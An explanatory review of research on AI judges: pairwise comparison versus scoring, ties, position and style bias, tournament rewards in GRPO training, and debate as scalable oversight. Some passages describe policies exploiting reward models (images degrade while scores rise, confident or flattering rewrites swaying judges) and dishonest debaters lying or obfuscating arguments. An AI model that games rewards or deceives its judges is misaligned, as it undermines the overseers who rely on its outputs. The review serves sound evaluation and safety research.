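Comparison has worked well in essay marking. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, cites a 2025 study by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama 3.1 8B marked essays by learners of English. Its agreement with human marks was 0.02 when it scored essays singly and 0.63 when it compared them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The gain is so large partly because the single scores had almost no agreement with human marks.

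### Ties that a comparison can settle

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) contains the clearest test of comparison on tied answers. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious answers from Llama models and one deliberately bad answer. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference labels from an existing dataset.

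The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of judge's pick}-\text{quality of random pick}}{\text{quality of best answer}-\text{quality of random pick}}$$

Among the four serious answers, GPT-5's scores recovered only 21.0%. The judge used about 20 of the 101 available scores, and 66.5% of the pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference labels. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of the prompts.

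The usual check on a judge, how well its scores correlate with reference labels across all answers, would have hidden this. That correlation was 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had received good answers, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to one prompt.

Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The judge could declare a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

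| | Scoring each answer | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when it picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On the 3,662 pairs that were tied by score but not by reference label, the judge picked the better answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large. Chance accuracy would be 50%, so the judge could detect many of the differences that its scores missed.

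Coarse scores may not be the whole explanation. In the 500-prompt subsample, averaging five scorings of each answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the judge's accuracy in picking the best answer only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Seeing two answers together may therefore help the judge in a way that finer scores don't, though this test used four answers instead of two.

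The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones that contain the deliberately bad answer. Even if both methods got all of these right, comparison would still be correct on about 79% of the other pairs and scoring on about 57%. Recovery is harder to correct for the easy pairs because it gives large differences more weight, so the 61.2% is probably too high for pairs of similar answers.

The reference labels are a more serious limitation. Landesberg takes them as given and calls them proxies for true quality. If they reflect the same preferences as GPT-5's judgments, the accuracy figures overstate how often GPT-5 found the better answer.

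The benefit of comparison also depends on how well the judge scores. In a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's scores tied 25% of the pairs and recovered 69%. Four other judges tied 55% to 61% and recovered 19% to 48%.

### A contrary result with four answers

Comparison did worse than scoring when Landesberg had judges choose the best of four answers. Scoring each answer takes four judge calls per prompt, and comparing every pair takes six. A third method made only four of the six comparisons.

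| Judge and method | Calls per prompt | Total tokens | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, scores | 4 | 199,087 | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, all pairs | 6 | 478,549 | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, some pairs | 4 | see below | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, scores | 4 | 180,389 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5, all pairs | 6 | 370,950 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, some pairs | 4 | see below | 73.2% |

Comparing all the pairs used 2.4 times as many tokens as scoring did with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5, because the judge reads two answers in every call. It still recovered less. Landesberg describes the third method, a simulation, as using the same number of tokens as scoring. But at the average number of tokens per comparison, four comparisons would use about 60% more than scoring with GPT-4.1-mini and 37% more with GPT-5. Comparison therefore recovered less than scoring even when it used more tokens.

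However, these results come from only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, with no confidence intervals. In the main study, recovery had a margin of error of about 2 points on 5,000 prompts. If the margin scales inversely with the square root of the sample size, it would be about 16 points on 100 prompts and 25 on 40. For both models, the difference between scoring and comparing all pairs is smaller than this margin, although using the same prompts for both methods should cancel some of the noise.

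Two details also suggest that chance played a large part. With both judges, using fewer comparisons gave better results than using all of them. GPT-5's scores also recovered 79.8% on these 40 prompts but only 21.0% in the main study, so either the sample was unusual or the two tests differed in some important way.

Combining comparisons can also bring ties back. If a judge compares every pair among four equally good answers and picks each winner at random, one answer wins all three of its comparisons only 50% of the time. Otherwise, at least two share first place. Even when one answer is best, the judge's errors can produce a tie for first.

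In a larger test on 3,741 prompts, comparison raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. The evidence that comparison helps with pairs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it hurts with four answers. A developer who wants to pick the best of several answers should still test comparison on that task.

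### Ratings hundreds of points apart

Comparisons can also rank whole models. An arena compares models' outputs in many pairs and uses the results to rate each model, as in chess. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both an arena and a rubric on 988 cases. Each case gave a model inconclusive evidence, such as the factual record of an industrial accident, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. The same judge model scored the outputs of 15 models from 1 to 5 on up to six qualities and also compared them in pairs.

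In the three scientific fields, 95% to 98% of rubric scores were 4 or higher. The models' average scores differed by less than one point in each field, while their arena ratings differed by 345 to 490 points. The researchers suggest that when there is no single right answer, it is easier for a judge to prefer one output than to give a low mark.

The rubric compressed the differences by a reported factor of 430 to 725, measured in rating points per rubric point. In biomedicine, for example, average rubric scores spanned 0.80 points (3.99 to 4.79) and ratings spanned 345 points (1,282 to 1,627), which gives a factor of about 430.

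This ratio compares unlike units. Converting the rubric scores to a scale from 0 to 100 would make the same difference 20 points and the ratio about 17. Also dividing the arena ratings by 100 would bring the ratio below 1. Neither change would affect how well either method separates the models.

A rubric can distinguish two models if the difference between their average scores is large compared with its uncertainty. Suppose a model's biomedical scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 244 cases, the standard error of its average is 0.03, so a range of 0.80 across models' averages would span 25 standard errors. A rubric can therefore rank models reliably even when their averages are close, though it may still give most of their individual answers the same score.

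A better test is whether the rankings match those of experts. The arena's ranking was checked against 1,500 expert comparisons and agreed very closely in finance (a rank correlation of 0.97), fairly well in social science (0.85), and only moderately in biomedicine (0.53). The wide spread of ratings in biomedicine therefore didn't guarantee an accurate order. Zhong and colleagues compared only the arena's ranking with the experts', so their study doesn't show that the rubric's ranking was worse.

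The two methods disagreed about the order. The researchers had entered reference answers, drawn from the original papers and reports, as an anonymous competitor. In the largest comparison, with 31 entries, these answers came first under the rubric and eighth in the arena. The experts didn't rank the reference answers, so their ranking can't show which method was right.

Arena rankings were more reliable than single verdicts. When the team repeated the matches with a second judge, the two judges agreed on only 66% of them, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and models moved by about one place on average. Errors partly cancel out over hundreds of matches, but not when a developer is choosing between two answers to one prompt.

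### A null result on counterspeech

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) found no consistent benefit from comparison. Twelve open-weight models judged counterspeech, or replies that challenge hateful posts, both by scoring each reply and by comparing replies in pairs. The researchers then converted the individual scores into pairwise verdicts. Neither method agreed significantly better with experts, whether the two replies answered the same post (*p* = 0.073) or different ones (*p* = 0.188).

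Many of the models gave every reply the same score, so scoring did badly with them. But Qwen 2.5 72B used more of the scale, and it judged coherence better by scoring replies than by comparing them. Its agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.35 with scores and 0.25 with comparisons.

This study provides little evidence about excellent answers, since 95% of the expert scores for coherence were 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts also scored each reply on its own, and the researchers derived the "correct" preferences from those scores. About half the pairs of replies to the same post were tied as a result, so a judge that noticed a real difference between two tied replies would have lost credit for it.

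Agreement between judges was also a poor guide to accuracy. When comparing replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B, one of the better models, had an average agreement of 0.39 with the other models but only 0.11 with the experts. Adding judges of the same kind can therefore make a verdict look more certain without making it more accurate.

### Style can decide a close comparison

Direct comparison can draw a judge's attention to the wrong differences. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two sets of response pairs labelled by people, one with ordinary chatbot responses and one where the worse response looked polished but didn't follow the instruction.

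| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Deceptive pairs, scores | Deceptive pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Comparing two outputs was more accurate than scoring each separately on the ordinary pairs, but less accurate on the deceptive ones. The loss on deceptive pairs shrank from 16 points with the weakest judge to 2 with GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller with current models. Part of the contrast between the two sets arises because the researchers averaged over the marks a judge might give on the deceptive pairs, which breaks most ties, but used the mark the judge actually gave on the ordinary pairs.

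In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that the researchers checked, the judge chose the worse response even though its explanation correctly described that response's weaknesses. The researchers' remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68% to 78% but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. On the ordinary pairs, the change in accuracy ranged from −3 to +1 points.

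In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues measured how easily style changes a judge's verdict. They took pairs in which a judge preferred one response, then had a model rewrite the other to sound more confident, use more words or flatter the user. This reversed about 35% of the preferences when the judge compared the responses and 9% when it scored them separately.

Some of that stability may come from low resolution, since a judge that gave every response the same score would never change its preference but would be useless. Still, a difference this large rewards a policy in training for learning a confident tone instead of better content. The judges were open models from 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The two large ones were about as easily swayed as the two small ones.

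### Order and chance

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and score every answer 50 times. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

On average, about 14% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three pairs in ten, but on one reasoning task GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up only 44% of the time. Rewording the instructions without altering their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

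Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate small or nonexistent differences in quality. That explanation fits the unstable pairs. But a judge that picks the same answer 50 times out of 50 is responding to some difference between the two, even if their average scores are nearly equal. It could be a difference in quality that the scores are too coarse to show, or a difference in style.

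The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first, which won the majority on 21 of the 29 pairs. But the study describes "answer A" both as a fixed response and as whichever response came first, which can't both be true if the order was random. The 21 wins may reflect a preference for one model's answers instead of an order effect.

Swapping the order is still an easy precaution. If a judge always picks the first answer, each answer wins once and the result is a tie. Zhong and colleagues judged every match in both orders and averaged the verdicts. Swapping doesn't remove a preference for length or confidence, because an answer is just as long and confident when it comes second.

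Repeating the comparison reduces the effect of chance. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 with 95% probability on average, and the least stable pairs needed 15. As with repeated scoring, a stable verdict may still be wrong.

### Winners between equals

Many judges rarely declare a tie, even when ties are allowed. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with pairs of responses in which one had been rewritten in a different style. A program had confirmed that the responses followed all their formatting instructions. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the correct answer was always a tie.

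| Judge | Ties when scoring | Ties when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The judges' instructions listed a tie as one of three possible verdicts. The judges still picked a winner in over 90% of the pairs, and every one of those verdicts was wrong.

The same problem probably affected some of Landesberg's pairs. The published figures imply that about 520 of the 7,000 pairs tied under both GPT-5's scores and the reference labels. Comparison produced so few ties overall that it must have picked a winner in at least 60% of those pairs. Some of those winners may have been better, since reference labels can also be too coarse, but there is no way to tell from the study.

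Statistical models of comparison can include ties. Zhong and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. If two outputs have strengths *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>*, then

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{p_ip_j}}{p_i+p_j+\nu\sqrt{p_ip_j}}$$

where a larger ν makes ties more common. With ν = 1, equally strong outputs tie a third of the time. If one is nine times as strong as the other, they tie 23% of the time and the stronger one wins 69% of the time. The model uses ties as evidence that two outputs are close, but it can't recover ties that the judge never declared.

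A developer can ask the judge for a probability instead of a winner. When Landesberg asked a judge model how likely it was that one answer was better, its estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for the probabilities it computed internally when choosing a letter. But when the judge stated a 60% to 80% chance that the first answer was better, that answer was better only 46% of the time.

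### Preferences that go in circles

Comparisons, unlike scores, may not produce a consistent order, because a judge can prefer F to G, G to H, and H to F. Tripathi and colleagues list such intransitive preferences among the known weaknesses of comparison.

This can happen even with a careful judge, such as one that prefers whichever reply is better on at least two of three qualities.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
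|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | F | G | H |
| Clarity | G | H | F |
| Brevity | H | F | G |

Reply F beats G on thoroughness and brevity, G beats H on thoroughness and clarity, and H beats F on clarity and brevity. If the judge reaches each of these verdicts at the same rate, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same strength, so they are tied again even though the judge picked a winner in every comparison.

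### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs. A rollout group of 16 responses has 120 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 240 judgements, while scoring each response once takes 16. Comparing each pair 11 times would take 1,320. Tournaments need far fewer, as the next section explains.

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to judge every output against the same anchor, an answer whose quality the developer already knows. Sixteen responses then need only 16 comparisons, or 32 if each pair is judged in both orders. But the anchor's quality is fixed, so the developer needs a better one once nearly every output beats it.

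Wang and colleagues improved pointwise scoring by using a baseline answer as an anchor. Several models first answer a prompt, and a judge compares their answers to derive weighted criteria. The judge then evaluates the baseline answer and uses that evaluation as a reference when scoring the others. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, accuracy rose from 57% with plain scoring to 65% with the criteria and 70% with both the criteria and the baseline answer. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of outputs, because the judge doesn't compare them with each other during scoring.

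### Whether the winner is good enough

A comparison shows which of two outputs is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Suppose two replies to the warfarin question explain the risks of ibuprofen, but neither includes advice that the man go to hospital. A judge would pick the clearer one, and its verdict would not show that both are dangerous. Likewise, the top-ranked model in an arena may be unfit for release.

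An anchor can help here too. A developer can require new replies to consistently beat one that physicians have approved as the minimum acceptable standard. The reference answers in the arena of Zhong and colleagues, which were derived from human experts, gave the models a similar point of comparison. But the anchor's position depends on the judge. Among 16 competitors, the reference answers ranked fourth with one judge and seventh with the other. A judge that prefers a confident tone could also rank a dangerous reply above the approved one.

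Explicit criteria are safer for requirements that an answer must meet. A developer can use a rubric to reject replies that don't send the man to hospital, then compare the rest. Scores can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In Landesberg's data, picking the higher-scored answer when scores differed and comparing only the tied pairs would have been correct about 77% of the time. Comparing every pair was correct 81% of the time, but would have taken two-thirds more comparisons and left the developer without a score for any answer.

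## Ranking answers against each other during training

A comparison produces a winner, but GRPO needs a reward for every response in a rollout group. The simplest conversion is the win rate, the share of the other responses in the group that a response beats. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used win rates to train a text-to-image model.

### Win rates instead of near-identical scores

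The team first trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on ordinary scores. The model drew eight images for each prompt, and they were often so alike that a reward model gave them almost the same score. The scores kept rising while the images got worse. With the reward model HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark.

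Wang and colleagues attribute the deterioration in images to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which turns tiny score gaps into large advantages. As this explanation predicts, images deteriorated sooner in training with HPSv2, whose scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's. But two reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

In a controlled experiment, which gives better evidence, the team kept UnifiedReward's scores but used them only to decide which of two images won, then trained on the resulting win rates. Most of the drift towards dark images disappeared. The full method, Pref-GRPO, gets its win rates from a different judge model that compares two images side by side. The table shows how well the trained models' images matched their prompts on two benchmarks.

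| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Converting scores into win rates accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained over score-based training on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came with the new judge, and the experiment can't separate the effect of comparing images from that of using a better judge model.

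The paper also credits the wider spread of win rates. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides both raw scores and win rates by their standard deviation. A more likely benefit is that win rates limit outliers. Suppose seven images score between 0.800 and 0.803, and an eighth scores 0.810 because it is darker. With raw scores, the dark image gets an advantage of about 2.5. With win rates, it gets 1.53, the most any image can get when all eight have different win rates.

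### Noise as large as the differences

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that plan trips and write research reports. They first checked how much of the spread in ordinary scores was noise. For one example prompt, a judge scored every answer in the group once, then rescored each one many times. The repeated scores for a single answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers.

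A single round of scoring already includes that noise, so stable differences between the answers can account for little of the spread. The judge may have missed real differences, or the answers may have been about equally good. The measurement can't show which, and ranking the answers would be justified only if there were real differences to find.

ArenaRL's judge reads two attempts together, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and scores both. It then scores them again in reverse order, and the attempt with the higher total wins. Comparing every pair this way takes a lot of compute, so ArenaRL tests five tournament designs.

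### A tournament for eight answers

Suppose a group contains eight travel plans, numbered from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), and the judge always prefers the better plan in any pair.

A round-robin tournament compares each of the eight plans with every other. Plan 1 wins seven times, plan 2 six times, and so on, so the 28 comparisons give the exact order.

Anchor-based ranking needs only seven comparisons for eight plans, because the judge compares each of the other plans with a single anchor. The policy writes the anchor by always choosing the most likely next word, and writes the others with some randomness. If plan 5 is the anchor, plans 1 to 4 beat it and plans 6 to 8 lose to it. The order within each set depends on the scores the judge gave during those comparisons. If plans 1 and 2 both got 9 out of 10 against the anchor, they tie, so the ranking still can't separate the top answers.

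Seeded single elimination uses the seven anchor comparisons only to set up a knockout draw, which takes seven more comparisons. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on, with the top two seeds in opposite halves. If the anchor comparisons wrongly put plan 2 ahead of plan 1, the two still meet in the final, where plan 1 wins. Plans that are eliminated in the same round are ordered by the scores they have collected, so the ranking is less reliable lower down.

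Seeding matters because a random draw puts the two best plans in the same half of the bracket three times in seven. The second-best plan then loses before the final, even with a perfect judge.

The remaining designs are double elimination, in which an answer is eliminated after two losses, and the Swiss system, in which answers with equal records are compared for a fixed number of rounds. The table shows how many comparisons each design needs for eight answers, and each comparison takes two judge calls. It also shows how often the trained policy's travel plans beat those of strong commercial models, excluding ties.

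| Design | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination came within half a point of round-robin at half the cost. With 16 answers it needs 30 comparisons instead of 120.

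The differences between the designs are uncertain because the test had only 250 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about three points. All five designs clearly improved on the starting policy, but the 2.3-point lead of seeded over double elimination could easily be chance. The order of the designs also varied across the five kinds of travel request, which had 50 prompts each. On requests to compare transport options, for example, double elimination won 33.7% of the time and round-robin only 23.6%. These figures compare the policies that training produced, not the rankings, so they don't measure how often a tournament with fewer comparisons puts answers in the wrong order.

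### The gains over standard training

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used seeded single-elimination tournaments, in groups of 16 for travel and writing and 8 for research reports. They started from a policy trained on example answers. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Travel plans, win rate | Research reports, win rate | Reports completed | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
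| Examples only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO with scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

The gains are large, but ranking may not explain all of them. The judge that scored answers for GRPO and GSPO received only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also received the reasoning and tool calls. A fairer test would give the scoring judge the same material.

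The research results also reflect whether agents finished their reports, which is much simpler to judge than a fine difference in quality. Most agents ran out of room before finishing, and the win rates count only finished reports, so GRPO's 25.2% rests on 17 reports and ArenaRL's 64.3% on 99. A scoring judge could have given unfinished reports zero. The writing results are better evidence that comparisons help, since those tasks don't depend on tools.

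### Learning to score from comparisons

Another approach uses comparisons to train the judge, which then scores each answer alone. The compute needed for judging during policy training therefore grows only in proportion to the number of answers. A conventional Bradley–Terry reward model works this way, but it outputs a number without any reasoning. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10.

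Their training data was about 21,000 pairs of responses in which people had clearly preferred one. The judge graded each response in a pair separately, four times. A grading of the preferred response earned a reward of +1 if its score was above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. To earn +1, a grading of the rejected response had to be below the preferred response's average.

Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 9, 7 and 8, and the rejected one gets 7, 8, 7 and 6, which average 7. The preferred response's 8s and 9 earn +1, and its 7 earns −1. If people had marked the preferred response as much better, a score would have to exceed 8 to earn +1, so only the 9 would.

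The 9 earns no more than the 8s in the first case, and this limit proved essential. When Song and colleagues tried a reward that kept growing with the gap between the scores, as the Bradley–Terry formula suggests, the scores moved towards the extremes and training collapsed. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, found the same tendency in an image judge. On a scale with a maximum, such a reward can create saturation by itself, because it pushes every preferred response towards full marks. Their remedy was also to stop increasing the reward once the gap is wide enough.

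For a group of eight answers, Song and colleagues' judge needed 8 calls, while RRM, a pairwise judge, needed 32 because it compared each answer with four others. Song and colleagues' judge took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, another pairwise judge, but using it shortened policy training by 61 hours.

It also worked well as a reward. The small model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and to 56.6% when the judge averaged four scores per answer. Both results beat RRM's, and the second also beat RM-R1's with about the same amount of compute.

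### Whether saturation comes back

A judge trained this way can still give two answers the same score. Song and colleagues' largest judge tied 8.2% of response pairs. Averaging eight scores per response reduced ties to 0.47% and raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%, with ties counting as half correct. Breaking all of those ties correctly would have added less than four points, so averaging must also have corrected some pairs the judge had previously misordered.

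Training on comparisons cut the share of image pairs that Bai and colleagues' judge tied from 40.9% to 12.2% on one benchmark and from 56.6% to 20.7% on another. That restored a good deal of resolution, but these benchmarks contain ordinary pairs, not the best outputs of a policy trained against the judge for weeks. Song and colleagues' instructions also assign every "flawless or near-flawless" response a score between 8 and 10, so tie rates could rise again as a policy improves.

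Bai and colleagues measured how much the spread of their judge's scores within a group changed during policy training. After 300 steps, it had fallen by 15%, compared with 51% for EditScore, a judge with eight times as many parameters. Despite this difference in spread, the image models trained with the two judges performed almost equally well, scoring 4.52 and 4.51 on one editing benchmark and 8.33 and 8.31 on another.

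A judge can also read the whole group at once. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to score and rank all the answers in a single output. The penalty for putting two answers in the wrong order depends on the true difference in their quality. If three answers deserve 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is penalised more than swapping the last two. This puts little pressure on the judge to invent differences between answers of nearly equal quality. However, Song and colleagues point out that scores given this way can shift when the other answers in the group change.

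### When the answers are equally good

When equally good answers get the same score, GRPO correctly gives none of them an advantage over the others. ArenaRL's published procedure, however, gives every answer a different rank, even when the judge's scores are equal. In the first round of the knockout, for example, an exact tie sends the lower seed through. A group of eight answers therefore always gets the same set of advantages, from +1.53 for first place to −1.53 for last, regardless of how much the answers differ.

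As with scoring errors, random choices between equally good answers mostly cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias doesn't. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In a round-robin of eight such answers, the longest wins an average of 4.2 of its seven comparisons instead of 3.5. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the longest answer's average advantage is about 0.5, a third of what the best answer would get from a perfect judge.

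The spread of win rates in a full round-robin can show when a judge is guessing. A perfectly consistent ranking of eight answers gives win rates with a standard deviation of 0.33, while coin tosses give about 0.19. GRPO removes this difference when it divides by the standard deviation, but a developer could check the spread first and skip groups that look random. The check would not catch a judge with a consistent preference unrelated to quality. A knockout has too few comparisons for this check, but the developer could count how often the winner changes when the order of the answers is reversed.

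Such reversals can be common. Bai and colleagues showed three models pairs of edited images in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice on 54.7% of the pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so on 25.5%. When it made the same choice both times, it was right about 71% of the time.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing training on noise when they reversed a random 10% of the judge's verdicts. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the 63.6 for score-based training. But random reversals are the easy case, because they pull every image's expected win rate towards one half without changing the order, and GRPO's division then restores the size of the advantages. The experiment didn't test a bias that always favours the same style, or groups in which the images were equally good.

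### Who judged the results

ArenaRL's results are the most likely to reflect the preferences of its training judge. Qwen3-Max chose the winners during training and was also one of the two judges in the travel and research tests, where the published win rates average its verdicts with Claude Sonnet 4's. Separate win rates for each judge would show how much of the gain depends on Qwen3-Max.

Zhang and colleagues report that model and human evaluations agreed 73.9% of the time, and take this as a sign that the policy didn't just learn the judge's preferences. An overall agreement rate can't establish that, because the model evaluations could still favour the trained policy in the cases where the two disagreed. They also report a rise from 69% to 80% in a "core business metric" at Amap, Alibaba's map service, but don't define the metric.

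Pref-GRPO's evaluation was more independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the UniGenBench images and agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of a sample of 400 judgements. Pref-GRPO also outperformed score-based training on the two outside benchmarks, though by less than on UniGenBench, with gains of 3.3 points on GenEval and 1.7 on T2I-CompBench.

Pref-GRPO also scored highest on three measures of image quality that were not used in training. This is limited reassurance, because the measures evidently miss at least one fault that a person can see at a glance. The model trained on HPSv2 scores also beat the original model on all three, despite its oversaturated colours.

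Song and colleagues' policy test didn't need a judge because MMLU-Pro has an answer key. The test shows that a scorer trained on comparisons can help train a model to answer more questions correctly. Equivalent evidence for choosing between two excellent travel plans or pictures would be blind ratings by people who had no part in training the judge.

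## Debate and critics as ways to find hidden differences

Finer scales, new criteria and tournaments all depend on what the judge notices. When a judge overlooks a real difference, such as the wrong notice period in the contract summary, a critic can point it out, so the judge only has to check one clause instead of searching the whole contract.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies how much checking a person has to do without a critic's help. In one example, an organiser looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by testing its requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of 1,000 requirements, the organiser has to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. More checks also mean more chances for a mistake. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict once in 1,000 checks, a faultless schedule passes all 950 checks only 39%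 of the time. If a critic knows which requirement is broken and points to it, the organiser has to check only that one.

### The debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models to argue against each other before a human judge. Both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each model for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win, even when the judge knows much less than the debaters.

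"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply can change the judge's mind, but the judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, because good debaters go straight to the points that decide the question.

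Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how far this could extend a judge's reach. Let *H* be a judge that can quickly check a short statement. If a single model argues for its answer to a question *q*, the judge can confirm the answer when there is some argument *x* that passes the check. With an opponent, the argument also has to survive every possible reply *y*:

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\;H(q,x,y)=1$$

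More turns let the same judge settle harder questions. If the debaters are perfect and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. Her two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one count is wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half and repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

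The team also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest program and a lying one each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, where a win required beating all nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%.

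This experiment was an easy test for the honest debater because the rules guaranteed that every revealed pixel was real. The liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, whereas a language model can also invent a quotation.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob can win the argument about primes only if he can tell which half of the range Alice got wrong. In harder cases, he may know her argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims too hard for anyone to check, including the debater. According to the paper, this happened without prompting in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020.

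An earlier reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a modest amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

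The 2025 paper keeps the shorter debates but changes Bob's job. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob has to name the false step, and his guess is right only 1% of the time. Under the new rules, he gives every step a 99% chance of being true, and Alice can't show that any of these numbers is unreasonable. Her argument fails because its conclusion needs every step to be true, and 100 steps at 99% each don't establish that.

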